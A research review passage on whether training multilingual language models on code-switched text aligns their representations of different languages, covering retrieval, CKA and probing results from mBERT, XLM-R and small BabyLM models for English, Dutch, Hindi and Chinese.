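Mixing also changes which words the model has to predict. Suppose a program replaces "dog" with "hond" at a fixed rate *e* wherever "dog" occurs in English text. With *e* = 0.3, a context in which "dog" originally had a 10% chance of coming next now gives "dog" 7% and "hond" 3%. A context in which it had a 1% chance gives them 0.7% and 0.3%. A model that predicts the mixed text as well as possible must reproduce this ratio in every context:

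P(dog | *h*) / P(hond | *h*) = (1 − *e*) / *e*

Both probabilities have the same sum in the denominator of the softmax formula, so it cancels out. Taking logarithms gives:

*h* · (*u*<sub>dog</sub> − *u*<sub>hond</sub>) = ln((1 − *e*) / *e*)

For *e* = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.85. It doesn't depend on *h*, so it is the same whether the text is about pets, farming or the police. For any two such contexts *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, subtracting one equation from the other gives:

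(*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>) · (*u*<sub>dog</sub> − *u*<sub>hond</sub>) = 0

The two output vectors therefore agree in every direction along which these contexts vary. The score of "dog" is still higher than that of "hond" by a constant 0.85. The output vectors can produce this offset only if the contexts share a component, which could come from the narrow cone that the hidden states occupy. In models that also add a separate stored number to each word's score, the offset could come from that number instead.

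The switching rate determines the size of the offset, which is zero at *e* = 0.5 and 4.6 at *e* = 0.01. With no switching, the offset has no finite optimum. "Hond" never appears in these contexts, so further training can always improve the predictions by pushing the two scores further apart.

If the program also inserts English words into Dutch text at the same rate, the value is 0.85 in English contexts and −0.85 in Dutch ones. The model still needs some direction that separates the two languages, although good predictions require less separation than they would without mixed text. The calculation therefore gives no reason to expect strong alignment.

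This idealised illustration assumes that switching is random at a fixed rate and that the model has enough capacity and training to reach the optimum, which is doubtful for rare words. If a translation has several tokens, the result applies only to the first. More natural mixing does not have a fixed rate. Rooryck and colleagues instructed their language model to switch only where the grammar permits, so the rate varies with the context. They also left a third of their corpus unmixed, so one Dutch word in an English sentence is a sign that more will follow. In sentence-level switching, the first word of a sentence largely determines the language of the rest, so *e* is close to 0 or 1 after it.

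Even where the assumptions hold, mixing languages may teach the model wrong associations. The English word "spring" can mean a season or a metal coil, but the Dutch word "lente" means only the season. A program that always replaces "spring" with "lente" would teach the model to expect "lente" in a sentence about mattresses.

### What aligns languages without mixed text

Languages can also align when each training text is in a single language, so mixing can't be the only cause. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) trained masked-word models on English paired with French, Russian or Chinese. They varied what the two languages shared, especially anchors, which are identical strings that occur in both languages, such as "DNA" or "Paris". In one setting, they added anchors through code-switching, using a program that replaced words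 with dictionary translations 30% of the time, up to 15% of the words in a batch. The table shows the models' accuracy on XNLI in the second language after fine-tuning on English alone.

| Setting | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.6% | 68.7% | 68.3% |
| No anchors | 72.1% | 67.5% | 67.7% |
| Extra anchors from code-switching | 74.0% | 69.8% | 72.1% |
| Separate input and output vectors | 72.7% | 63.6% | 60.8% |
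| Separate layers 1–3 | 72.4% | 65.0% | 63.1% |
| Separate layers 1–6 | 61.9% | 43.6% | 37.4% |

Removing every anchor lowered performance only slightly, but giving each language its own copy of the first six of the eight layers reduced accuracy in Chinese almost to the 33% expected from guessing. Shared parameters therefore mattered far more than shared words. Code-switching helped Chinese most and French hardly at all. On recognising names of people and places, the French score fell from 79.8 to 76.1, while the Chinese score rose from 63.6 to 66.8. These scores measure transfer between languages, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment.

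Giving each language its own input and output vectors did more damage than removing anchors. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that a shared output layer helps, which fits the argument about output vectors, although this setting also gave each language its own vectors for word position. In their models, a word's input and output vectors are the same, so training that changes one also changes the other.

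Wu and colleagues suggest that shared layers are enough because different languages give rise to similarly shaped representations, and a model saves capacity by making them overlap. They trained a separate model on each language and found that a rotation learned from parallel text could map one model's vectors onto another's fairly well. Training one model on two languages made their representations somewhat more similar than those of separate models, but the gain was smaller for more distant languages.

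Dufter and Schütze examined the capacity argument with an artificial language, "Fake-English", which they made by giving every English token a new number. The two languages therefore had identical grammar and no words in common. A small masked-word model trained on the New Testament in both languages scored 0.70 on an average of sentence retrieval and word translation. The model still shared punctuation-like marker tokens and position vectors between the languages, and its training inserted random words from either one. Removing all three links cut the score to 0.12. In a model whose vectors were 12 times as long, removing them cut the score to zero even though the model still predicted words well, so a model with spare capacity can apparently keep two languages apart.

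Word order had an even larger effect. Reversing every Fake-English sentence lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.01. Real languages rarely differ so drastically, and milder changes do less harm. In *When is BERT Multilingual?*, Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021) fine-tuned models on either an original language or an altered version of it, then tested both on the altered version. On XNLI, the models fine-tuned on the original scored 10.2 points lower than the others when the alteration reversed word order, but only 0.9 points lower when it imitated the syntax of another real language. The gap was 1.0 point when only the script changed. Combining a new script with reversed or scrambled order produced a much larger gap than changing the order alone, which suggests that shared words matter most when languages also differ in structure. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual Masked Language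 Models* (2022) also reports that constituent order contributes little to transfer, as does which words occur together, and identifies composition as the key.

The experiments described so far used masked-word models. Next-word models seem to need more help to align languages, at least in artificial settings. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) trained next-word models on move sequences from the board game Othello, written in several invented languages that each had their own names for the moves. To measure alignment, they trained a small classifier to read the state of the board from the model's hidden states in one language, then tested it on another. With no shared names, the classifier got 53% of the squares right, compared with about 97% within a single language. One shared name raised this to 82%, and two raised it to 97%. When moves in the second language consisted of varying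 numbers of tokens, it took four shared names to reach 97%.

These few anchors aligned moves that had different names in each language. They also worked indirectly, since the classifier still got 90% of the squares right when two languages had no names in common but each shared two with a third. Code-switching creates anchors of this kind, because "hond" then appears in both Dutch and English text with the same meaning. If natural languages behaved the same way, mixing a modest share of the vocabulary could align much of the rest. But Othello has only 60-odd moves and a board identical in every language, whereas natural languages have tens of thousands of words whose meanings don't match exactly.

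Hua and colleagues also trained models that read moves in either language but predicted them in a single shared one. This aligned the languages' representations without anchors, and fine-tuning on one language then improved performance in the other. Anchors alone had produced alignment but not this transfer. Mixed text only partly provides a shared output language, because the next word can still be in either language.

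Larger models have also failed to match two artificial languages without help. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* trained next-word models on two copies of English with different tokens. The two copies' input vectors were arranged similarly, but corresponding tokens did not end up close together. When corresponding tokens were made to share half of their input vectors, a fact learned in one copy was 82.7% as useful in the other as a fact learned there directly. Sharing a fifth reduced this to 8.6%. Starting corresponding tokens with identical vectors gave 78.6%, but training then moved the vectors apart.

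It is unclear why these copies stayed apart while English and Fake-English did not, because the experiments differed in training task, model size and amount of text. Next-word prediction doesn't rule out alignment between natural languages, which share names, numerals and loanwords. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) examined three versions of BLOOM, a next-word model trained on 46 natural languages. It found that languages came to encode features such as grammatical number in overlapping sets of hidden-state dimensions. In the two smaller versions, the overlap almost vanished at one point late in training, and it recovered in only one of them.

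### What the explanation predicts

If languages align because their words appear in shared contexts, mixing in random words should not align them. A random Dutch word before "barked" gives the model no information about who barked. The model does best to ignore such words, so it might represent them all similarly, but it has no reason to match each one with its translation. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* reports supporting evidence from a different technique, replacing Arabic words with English tokens of the same meaning. With this technique, a fact learned in one language was 12.6% as useful in the other as one learned there directly. Shuffling the dictionary, so that the languages shared tokens but not their meanings, reduced this to 3.0%.

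Words that the program never switches should also align better, but less than switched ones. If the program never switches "otter", the calculation for "dog" and "hond" places no constraint on it. But "otter" passes through the same layers as the switched words and appears near many of them, so some of the effect should spread to it, as it did in the Othello models.

The gain should be largest for pairs of languages with different scripts, because they start with few anchors and mixing adds more to them than to a pair like English and Dutch. Wu and colleagues' results for French and Chinese fit this prediction. The gain may be limited for distant languages, though, because they also have fewer words that can replace one another without disturbing the sentence.

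It is least clear what the explanation predicts if the model is then trained on unmixed text. To predict well, the model would again have to separate "dog" from "hond", and nothing in the training task would preserve their similarity. The two languages' representations therefore seem likely to become somewhat less similar, as with the copies of English that started with identical vectors. However, the model could separate the languages along one direction and leave the others almost unchanged. The languages' average vectors would then move apart, but translation retrieval could remain good. Rooryck and colleagues' experiments test all four predictions.

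### The case for translation alone

Another possible explanation is that the gain comes only from the translations that mixed text supplies, rather than from the mixing itself. If so, appending full translations to unmixed documents would work just as well. A model trained to predict the next word could predict an appended Dutch translation more accurately by using the English text before it, so training would reward matching words across the two languages even if no sentence mixed them.

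*Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* attributes its gains over unmixed training for English and Dutch to the code-switched context alone, but the rival account also predicts those gains.

Some evidence suggests that matching content helps by itself. Deshpande and colleagues found that transfer was best when the two languages' training texts were translations of each other, even though the model never saw a sentence next to its translation. When Dufter and Schütze trained a model on one half of the New Testament in English and the other half in Fake-English, the alignment score fell from 0.70 to 0.25. That drop may overstate the effect, because each language also had only half as much text and the model learned to predict the text less well.

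Dufter and Schütze's result is harder to explain as added information, because they used no dictionary or parallel text. They trained static word vectors on each language's own text, mapped the two sets onto each other automatically, and replaced words with their neighbours in the other language. The word pairs therefore came from the unmixed text. Still, a separate algorithm found the pairs, and the model may have benefited from being given them in any form.

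The accounts' predictions differ most clearly when the same translations are appended to documents instead of switched into sentences. If only the translations matter, both methods should raise alignment equally. If shared context matters too, switching should raise it more, especially for words that appear in the same sentence frames in both languages.

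## Does fine-tuning multilingual encoders on code-switched text align them?

Much of the early work took a pretrained encoder, usually mBERT, and trained it a little further on code-switched text. Some researchers switched words in labelled examples into other languages while fine-tuning the encoder on a task. Others continued its pretraining on unlabelled code-switched sentences. Between 2020 and 2024 they reported many task scores but few measurements of hidden states. Most studies also didn't compare the encoder's alignment with that of a control trained on unmixed text.

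### CoSDA-ML: large gains and one plot

CoSDA-ML, the method that Qin and colleagues published in 2020, needs only labelled English examples and bilingual dictionaries. A program prepares each batch of training examples in four steps:

1. It chooses sentences at random and leaves the others in English.
2. It chooses words at random within those sentences.
3. It chooses a language at random for each of those words, so one sentence can contain several languages.
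4. It replaces each word with a dictionary translation. If the dictionary lists several, it picks one at random.

Replacing the words doesn't change the sentence's label. For example, a film review that begins "it's a very sincere work" becomes "it's a 非常 aufrichtig work", with "very" in Chinese and "sincere" in German. The program makes new random replacements for every batch, so the mixture changes each time a sentence is reused. Qin and colleagues tried mixing rates from 40% to 100% for both sentences and words.

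They tested the method on five tasks in 19 languages. The table compares mBERT fine-tuned on plain English with mBERT fine-tuned on the mixed examples.

| Task and language | English only | CoSDA-ML |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI, average of 15 languages | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| Document topics, average of 8 languages | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| Positive or negative sentiment, Basque | 73.1 | 85.7 |
| User's intent, Spanish | 73.7 | 94.8 |
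| User's intent, Thai | 28.2 | 76.8 |
| User's complete goal in a dialogue, German | 15.0 | 63.2 |

The gains are largest in the dialogue tasks, where a few words such as "alarm" or "weather" often determine the answer. They are smaller on XNLI, which requires judging how two sentences relate, and Swahili gained only 0.6 points there. Creating new mixed sentences for every batch also helped. With one fixed set of mixed sentences, accuracy on Thai intents was 74.8%.

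These gains could come from better alignment or simply from training on useful foreign words paired with the right labels. In another experiment, Qin and colleagues replaced mBERT with a BiLSTM, an older type of network that had no multilingual pretraining, and code-switching improved every score in every language. Without that pretraining, what the BiLSTM learned about languages such as Spanish and Thai came from the inserted words.

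The only direct evidence about representations is one visual comparison. Qin and colleagues picked three intents, took 100 sentences for each, and recorded the vector of the marker token at the start of each sentence. They plotted these vectors with t-SNE, which maps them to two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. Sentences in different languages hardly overlapped in mBERT's plot but did overlap in the plot of the model trained with CoSDA-ML. Qin and colleagues concluded that the method aligns languages.

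The plot is weak evidence for that conclusion. The prediction head takes this marker vector as input, so training pushes the vector to depend on the intent. A model that identifies 94.8% of Spanish intents correctly must already place most Spanish sentences on the right side of the head's boundaries. Sentences with the same intent can also differ in meaning, so a model could place "Wake me at seven" and "cancel my alarms for Sunday" side by side and still be useless for finding translations. Qin and colleagues also don't state whether the mBERT in the plot had been fine-tuned on the English task. If it had not, learning the task could explain the difference between the plots, even without code-switching. They inferred alignment from a plot and task scores and reported no alignment score before or after training.

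### Plots that compare something else

In *BERTologiCoMix*, Santy, Srinivasan and Choudhury (2021) instead continued mBERT's pretraining on unlabelled code-switched text. They call this "finetuning", but at this stage the model was trained only to fill gaps in sentences, not to perform a downstream task. They compared three kinds of mixed text for English–Spanish and English–Hindi, with 100,000 sentences of each. The first was made by swapping individual words between parallel sentences. The second was made by swapping parts of sentences only where a linguistic theory of code-switching permits it. The third consisted of real messages, mostly from social media.

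They also used t-SNE to plot groups of English–Spanish sentences, where each group contained versions of one sentence with different amounts of switching. The versions were scattered in the original mBERT but formed tight clusters in a copy trained on English–Hindi text. That copy had not been trained on mixed English–Spanish text, so it had apparently learned something general about mixed sentences.

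This before-and-after comparison was made only by eye and has no control trained on unmixed text. It also compares mixed sentences with other mixed sentences. Two versions of a half-Spanish sentence share many of their words, so a model can represent them similarly even if it represents an entirely English sentence very differently from its entirely Spanish translation.

The other results of Santy and colleagues give no clear evidence of alignment either. On tasks with mixed input, the extra training changed most scores by about a point or less, and on English–Hindi inference, training on any of the three kinds of text lowered the average score. They also measured how well the activity of mBERT's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, distinguishes mixed sentences from unmixed ones. This measure rose after training on mixed text, so the model had become more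 sensitive to mixing, which is different from treating two languages alike.

Feng, Li and Koehn (2022), in *Toward the Limitation of Code-Switching in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found that code-switching can hurt performance on some tasks. They fine-tuned mBERT to label each word's part of speech and, as a separate task, to identify words that belong to names, with 15% of the English words switched into other languages. Averaged over more than 30 languages and three runs, switching lowered the part-of-speech score from 74.73 to 74.59 and the name score from 75.62 to 74.31. Some individual languages changed much more, in both directions. On the name task, Spanish fell from 84.1 to 77.1, while Tagalog rose from 74.4 to 80.6. Switching more words lowered the part-of-speech average further.

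Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to grammar. When a German noun is inserted into an English sentence, the model computes the noun's hidden state from the surrounding English words in English order, and training adjusts the model to that setting. At test time, the noun appears among German words. A model can still do well despite this mismatch when a task needs one label for the whole sentence, but labelling each word depends on the relations between neighbouring words. In the lower half of the network, their method rebuilds the hidden states of switched words from those of the original English sentence. This raised the averages to 75.86 and 76.39.

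They also plotted tokens from the sixth layer along the direction in which the vectors vary most. After ordinary code-switched training, the inserted words in two example sentences lay well apart from the English words around them, but after training with the remedy, they lay among the English words. This plot is compatible with Qin and colleagues' plot, despite appearing to show the opposite, because languages can differ along one prominent direction and still be aligned along others. It also compares words with their neighbours rather than their translations, and it leaves out the original mBERT, so it does not show whether either training method brought the languages closer than they had been.

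### Better retrieval without a test of its cause

Retrieval seems to be the task most likely to reveal alignment, because it directly uses distances between vectors. In *Improving Cross-lingual Representation for Semantic Retrieval with Code-switching*, Maimaiti, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a system that matches customers' questions on shopping sites with entries in a list of known questions. They continued an encoder's pretraining on question pairs in which a program had replaced 10% of the words. The model learned to fill gaps and to give matching questions similar vectors and non-matching questions different ones. They then fine-tuned it on each language.

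The code-switched model ranked the right entry in the top 30 for 81.3% of searches, averaged over 11 languages, against 78.1% for the best competitor. The competitors had also had further pretraining on the shops' data, but without switching. The model did worse when trained without switching, and of the switching rates tested, 10% worked best. This comparison properly controls for the effect of mixing on the task, but it doesn't show whether mixing aligned the languages, because the shops' customers and lists mostly share a language, and a system can match Thai questions with Thai entries without bringing Thai any closer to English.

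The pattern of gains suggests another explanation. Many real questions in the data from Lazada, one of the shopping sites, already mixed languages. Maimaiti and colleagues give the share of mixed questions for four languages, and the gain over the best competitor in each language rises with that share.

| Language | Questions that are mixed | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 4.5% | 1.2 |
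| Malay | 27.9% | 2.9 |
| Filipino | 49.3% | 3.0 |
| Indonesian | 76.9% | 4.7 |

Four languages are too few to be conclusive, but we would expect this result if training on mixed text mainly helped the model read mixed questions. Maimaiti and colleagues also report that their model outperformed its competitors on Tatoeba, a collection of translated sentences. Tatoeba comes closer to measuring alignment, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because the competitors also lacked the training signal that pulls matching questions together.

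### When researchers measured all three kinds of text

In *Neither Here Nor There*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) measured alignment, which earlier work had examined only in plots. They assembled 21,139 sentences, each in three versions: English, Hindi in Devanagari script, and a mixture of Hindi and English in Roman letters, as people type it on social media. For example, "I liked this movie" might appear in the mixed version as "Mujhe yeh movie pasand aayi". With three versions, they could separately score English against Hindi, English against mixed text, and Hindi against mixed text.

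The mixed sentences came from existing collections with human English translations. Most lacked Hindi translations, so Mazumder and colleagues produced those with Google Translate. Machine translations may follow the English closely and make English and Hindi look better aligned than they are, but this should affect all the encoders, so it is unlikely to explain differences between them. With a different translation system, last-layer retrieval scores for mBERT and XLM-R stayed within about two points of the originals, although mBERT's averages over all layers shifted by up to 7.5 points.

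The study tested mBERT and XLM-R before and after continued pretraining on a large corpus of mixed Hindi–English text. Other researchers had already trained and published the adapted encoders, known as the Hing models. mBERT and XLM-R each have one adapted version trained on Hindi in Roman letters and another, labelled "Mixed", trained on Hindi in both Roman and Devanagari scripts.

For retrieval, each model had to pick a sentence's counterpart from 11 candidates of similar length, so guessing would succeed 9% of the time. The table shows the results for the last layer, averaged over both search directions.

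| Model | English–mixed | English–Hindi | Hindi–mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 48.8% | 54.3% | 32.7% |
| Hing-mBERT (Roman) | 62.3% | 32.9% | 26.8% |
| Hing-mBERT-Mixed (both scripts) | 64.4% | 51.3% | 49.2% |
| XLM-R | 50.6% | 56.6% | 39.4% |
| Hing-RoBERTa (Roman) | 68.5% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed (both scripts) | 89.7% | 84.1% | 75.3% |

In all four adapted models, English moved closer to code-switched text. In the two trained on text in Roman letters, English and Hindi moved apart, by 21 points in one model family and 35 in the other. The pattern held with 101 candidates instead of 11. The training still did what its designers wanted, since Hing-mBERT predicted hidden words in code-switched sentences far better than mBERT did.

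CKA, which compares how each set of sentences is arranged, gave similar results. In mBERT, English and Hindi were the most similar pair for most of the network, peaking at about 0.56 around layers 6 to 8. The score for English and mixed text peaked at about 0.52 in the early layers, and the score for Hindi and mixed text reached only about 0.33. In Hing-mBERT, the score for English and mixed text rose to about 0.78 around layers 4 and 5, while the score for English and Hindi fell. Mazumder and colleagues give no figure for that fall, so its size can only be judged from the retrieval scores.

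They describe a general trade-off in which adapting a model to code-switched text reduces its alignment between English and Hindi. Their results support this for Roman-script training, but much less for training in both scripts. Hing-mBERT-Mixed lost only three points on English–Hindi retrieval, and Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed gained 27.

Scores averaged over all 12 layers show a small loss for Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed, from 68.4% to 65.8%, but those averages are hard to trust. Between layers 6 and 7, accuracy from English to Hindi falls from 100% to 49.9% in XLM-R and from 100% to 45.7% in Hing-RoBERTa. Representations rarely change that much from one layer to the next, so a flaw in the scoring, such as the handling of near-ties, seems more likely. Over layers 7 to 12, which have no 100% scores, English–Hindi retrieval averages 52% in XLM-R, 30% in Hing-RoBERTa and 59% in Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed.

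The similarity measure also adds some noise. Mazumder and colleagues ranked candidates by dot product, which grows with vector length, so a few sentences with long vectors can rank first in many searches. This may be why mBERT found Hindi translations of English sentences 74.9% of the time but English translations of Hindi sentences only 33.8% of the time.

### Why closeness to mixed text is not closeness between languages

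A mixed sentence in Roman letters uses the same script as English and often contains English words, such as "movie" in the example, but it shares no characters with the same sentence in Devanagari. A model can therefore move its representations of mixed text closer to those of English by relying on the English words and learning what the romanized Hindi words around them mean, without changing how it represents Devanagari.

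Mixed text can link two languages only if its vectors are close to those of both. The angle between an English vector and a Hindi vector is at most the sum of their angles to a mixed-text vector. If mixed text has a cosine of 0.9 with each language, the cosine between English and Hindi must be at least 0.62. But if mixed text has a cosine of 0.9 with English and only 0.3 with Hindi, the cosine between English and Hindi can be as low as −0.15.

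In the Roman-script models, Hindi–mixed scores started low and fell further, even though the mixed sentences contained Hindi words. When Mazumder and colleagues predicted the vectors of mixed sentences from those of their English and Hindi versions, English predicted them better than Hindi in every model, and the two together predicted them best. In their t-SNE plots, English and mixed text merge after Roman-script training, while Hindi stays separate. In Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed, which has the best scores, mixed text lies between English and Hindi and partly overlaps both.

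The plots also cast doubt on the older ones. English and Hindi form clearly separate clusters in the plot of the original mBERT, even though they were its best-aligned pair when measured by retrieval. The lack of overlap that Qin and colleagues saw in mBERT therefore doesn't show that its languages were unaligned in the weak sense.

### What may have pushed English and Hindi apart

The 2026 comparison measthe model before and after fine-tuning but has no control trained on unmixed text. The loss could therefore come from the language mixing or from long training on Roman letters alone. Such training keeps changing the model's shared layers, and nothing in it preserves the model's ability to handle Devanagari. Fine-tuning on romanized Hindi without any English words might have done similar damage.

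Two results favour neglect as the explanation. The first is the contrast between scripts, since the models still trained on Devanagari lost little or gained. The second comes from a smaller experiment, in which Mazumder and colleagues continued XLM-R's gap-filling training on all three versions of their sentences, with no added objective for pulling translations together. Retrieval scores rose for every pair, including from 56.6% to 62.5% for English and Hindi. mBERT's results were less clear, as its English–Hindi score fell from 54.3% to 48.6% in the last layer but rose when averaged over layers. The text in this experiment also consisted of translations, which might have improved retrieval even without code-switching.

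The loss matters in practice because developers may use mixed text to adapt a model for Indian users. Mazumder and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders to detect hate speech in English and tested them on 457 messages in Devanagari Hindi, 291 of them harmless. On a scale from 0 to 1, XLM-R scored 0.62 and Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed scored 0.66. Both Roman-script models scored 0.389, the same score a model gets by labelling every message harmless.

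## What do controlled pretraining experiments find?

Training small models from scratch makes it practical to include a control trained on unmixed text, which most studies of mBERT and XLM-R lacked. In 2026, two groups did this for English, Dutch and Chinese, using nearly the same model. Both found that mixing brought the representations of English and Dutch closer together. For English and Chinese, one group found a very large gain in alignment and the other found a loss.

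Both groups followed the rules of BabyLM, an annual challenge to train language models on roughly as much language as a child hears. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, set out a new multilingual track with a limit of 100 million words, which a model may train on about ten times. The limit accounts for how many bytes each language needs to express the same content. They chose Dutch because it resembles English and shares its script, and Chinese because it does neither.

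### Sixty points of retrieval

Rooryck and colleagues trained eight models from different random starting points in each of eight conditions, for a total of 64. The models use the architecture of GPT-2 small, a decoder from 2019, and have about 98 million parameters. Every corpus was split equally between English, Dutch and Chinese. In the main mixed corpus, a third of the documents in each language had word-level switching, a third had sentence-level switching, and a third stayed monolingual.

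A large language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the mixed passages. Rooryck and colleagues chose it after testing four models on 36 passages. It produced acceptable versions 72% of the time, compared with 19% for the weakest model, which often translated whole passages when the two languages had different scripts. Automatic checks still rejected about half of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's attempts to put English or Dutch sentences into Chinese documents, usually because it had changed nothing or translated everything.

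The main models were trained on the documents in one of two orders. In shuffled order, the model made ten passes over documents of all kinds in random sequence. In the curriculum, it made ten passes over the word-level documents, then the sentence-level ones, then the monolingual ones. The unmixed controls used the same two orders and the same documents at each stage, but without code-switching. The last four rows of the table show further controls, all trained in shuffled order. The scores are retrieval P@1 with the CSLS correction, averaged over layers 6 to 11.

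| Training text | English–Dutch | English–Chinese | Dutch–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmixed, shuffled | 78.5% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Mixed, shuffled | 88.8% | 65.5% | 54.5% |
| Unmixed, curriculum | 79.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Mixed, curriculum | 87.5% | 61.4% | 52.5% |
| Word-level switching only | 85.5% | 48.1% | 38.5% |
| Sentence-level switching only | 86.1% | 46.6% | 37.4% |
| Appended translations | 86.0% | 25.3% | 20.6% |
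| Random foreign words | 76.2% | 4.2% | 3.4% |

Mixing raised English–Chinese retrieval by 60 points. Scores within a condition had a standard deviation of two points or less, so chance can't explain a difference this large. English–Dutch retrieval rose by only 10 points, which fits the prediction that languages with different scripts should benefit most. But English–Dutch retrieval had much less room to improve, and mixing still cut its errors almost in half.

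Even the models trained without mixing usually ranked the correct Chinese translation well above the middle of the list, so Rooryck and colleagues conclude that mixing strengthens an alignment that already exists.

### Which feature of the mixed text matters?

Random foreign words did not improve alignment. In this control, a program replaced about 35% of the words of three or more letters in a third of the corpus with random words from another language. In Chinese text, it inserted the random words instead. English–Chinese retrieval fell slightly, from 5.4% to 4.2%, so placing words from two languages side by side isn't enough. We would expect this if languages align because a word and its translation share contexts. Rooryck and colleagues conclude that the mixing has to be coherent in both grammar and meaning, but random words destroy both at once. Testing them separately would have required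 a corpus with correct translations in ungrammatical positions.

Word-level and sentence-level switching worked about equally well. Each alone produced roughly 70% of the full English–Chinese gain, although only a third of the corpus was mixed, compared with two-thirds in the main condition. The experiment can't show whether the main models did better because they combined the two forms or simply because they were trained on twice as much mixed text.

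The result for sentence-level switching is more surprising. This method replaces whole sentences with their translations, so the model never reads a sentence next to its own translation. Predicting a sentence in one language from the previous sentence in the other seems to be enough to align the two languages substantially.

To test the rival explanation that the model benefits from translations in any form, Rooryck and colleagues appended full translations to a third of the unmixed documents, then dropped some documents to stay within the word limit. English–Chinese retrieval rose by 20 points, about half the gain from either form of switching, so translations help without any mixing, but less than switching does.

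A different language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the appended translations, and its style may have affected the comparison. The pretrained models also read text in windows of 1,024 tokens, so a long document and its translation may not have fitted into the same window. The model that produced the switched text sometimes added a translation instead of replacing the original word. In one published example, the Chinese word for "grandpa" directly follows the Dutch word "opa". Models can learn translations directly from such pairs, so part of the effect of word-level switching may come from them rather than from shared contexts.

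### What the other measures add

Rooryck and colleagues also scored the curriculum models on four other measures. The table gives the unmixed models' score first and the mixed models' second. MEXA takes the maximum over layers. All other scores come from the layer where the mixed models' retrieval was best.

| Measure | English–Dutch | English–Chinese | Dutch–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.56 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.60 |
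| Cosine gap | 0.09 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.10 | 0.03 → 0.10 |
| Centroid distance | 0.33 → 0.36 | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.53 → 0.47 |
| MEXA | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.07 → 0.61 | not measured |

Every measure improved for English and Chinese. The cosine gap more than tripled and MEXA rose almost ninefold, but CKA increased by only 0.07. One possible reason is that CKA ignores rotation, so it would barely change if training only rotated the Chinese vectors to point the same way as the English ones. CKA is also biased upward on small tests, which makes its figures harder to interpret.

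The cosine gap would give a misleading ranking here. It was slightly larger for English and Chinese in the mixed models (0.10) than for English and Dutch in the unmixed models (0.09). But at the same layer, the mixed models found only 68% of the English–Chinese translations, while the unmixed models found 84% of the English–Dutch ones.

### Words that stayed in their own language

If mixing merely taught the models a list of word translations, only the switched words should align better. Rooryck and colleagues tested this with 1,102 pairs of words, matched for part of speech, number of tokens and, as closely as possible, frequency. The language model that mixed the text had inserted one word of each pair into text in another language, but had never inserted the other word or replaced it with a foreign one. For each word, they ranked a set of candidate translations by similarity and recorded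 the percentile of the correct one.

Compared with unmixed training, mixing raised the median percentile by 6.4 points for the words that the language model inserted and by 4.5 points, about 70% as much, for the words it did not insert. The gains came mostly from pairs with different scripts, since English and Dutch words were already close to their translations.

This result supports the prediction that alignment should spread from switched words to the rest of the vocabulary, but the test probably overstates the spread. Rooryck and colleagues classified words only by whether word-level switching had inserted them, so a word in the "never inserted" group could still have appeared in a translated sentence inside a foreign document. They could rule this out by repeating the test on the models trained with only word-level switching.

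### What happens when the mixing stops

Developers usually want a model that writes in one language at a time, so they may want to finish training on monolingual text. The curriculum models finished with ten passes over monolingual documents. Their retrieval improved during the earlier word-level and sentence-level stages and held up through the monolingual stage, ending at 61.4% for English and Chinese.

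Some loss of alignment had seemed likely in that last stage. The models may have separated their languages only along a few directions that hardly affect retrieval, or ten passes over a third of the corpus may have been too little training to undo the alignment. Large models are trained on far more text than this after any early stage, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the alignment would remain after that much training.

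### Dictionary replacement and the opposite result for Chinese

For *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training*, Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn trained similar GPT-2 models, each on only English and either Dutch or Chinese, with three models per condition. They produced the mixed text with a program that replaced words with their most probable dictionary translations, regardless of context. To stay within the BabyLM word limit, they built the dictionaries themselves, using software that matched words across 325,874 pairs of English and Dutch subtitles and 504,020 pairs of English and Chinese subtitles.

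They compared four versions of the mixed text, each with about 10% of the words switched over all of training. The rate either stayed constant or declined in four stages, reaching zero for the last quarter. The program switched either any word in the dictionary or only nouns, verbs and adjectives. The table shows P@1 when the models used English sentences to search among 1,000 candidates.

| Training text | English–Dutch | English–Chinese |
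|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| Any word, constant rate | 30.5% | 2.7% |
| Any word, declining rate | 20.2% | 2.7% |
| Nouns, verbs and adjectives, constant rate | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| Nouns, verbs and adjectives, declining rate | 17.2% | 2.6% |

Every version improved English–Dutch retrieval, and the simplest one more than doubled it. Every version also roughly halved English–Chinese retrieval. Searches in the opposite direction gave the same pattern.

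For Dutch, the declining rate of code-switching worked worse than the constant one. This may mean that some alignment fades when the mixing stops, although the declining versions also concentrated their switches in less of the text. Rooryck and colleagues' curriculum models also scored four points below their shuffled models for English and Chinese.

Measuring only the cosine similarity between translations is risky. Mixing raised the similarity between English words and their Chinese translations by more than it did for Dutch. But it also raised the similarity between random English and Chinese words, so the vectors had become more alike regardless of meaning. Retrieval got worse even for the versions limited to nouns, verbs and adjectives, although these had brought translated sentences slightly closer together.

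Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn also used CKA to compare the mixed models with the unmixed ones, one language at a time. The arrangement of English and Dutch sentences changed little, but the arrangement of Chinese sentences changed a lot. The four mixed versions were very similar to one another, so something they had in common must have caused most of the change.

### Why do the two studies disagree about Chinese?

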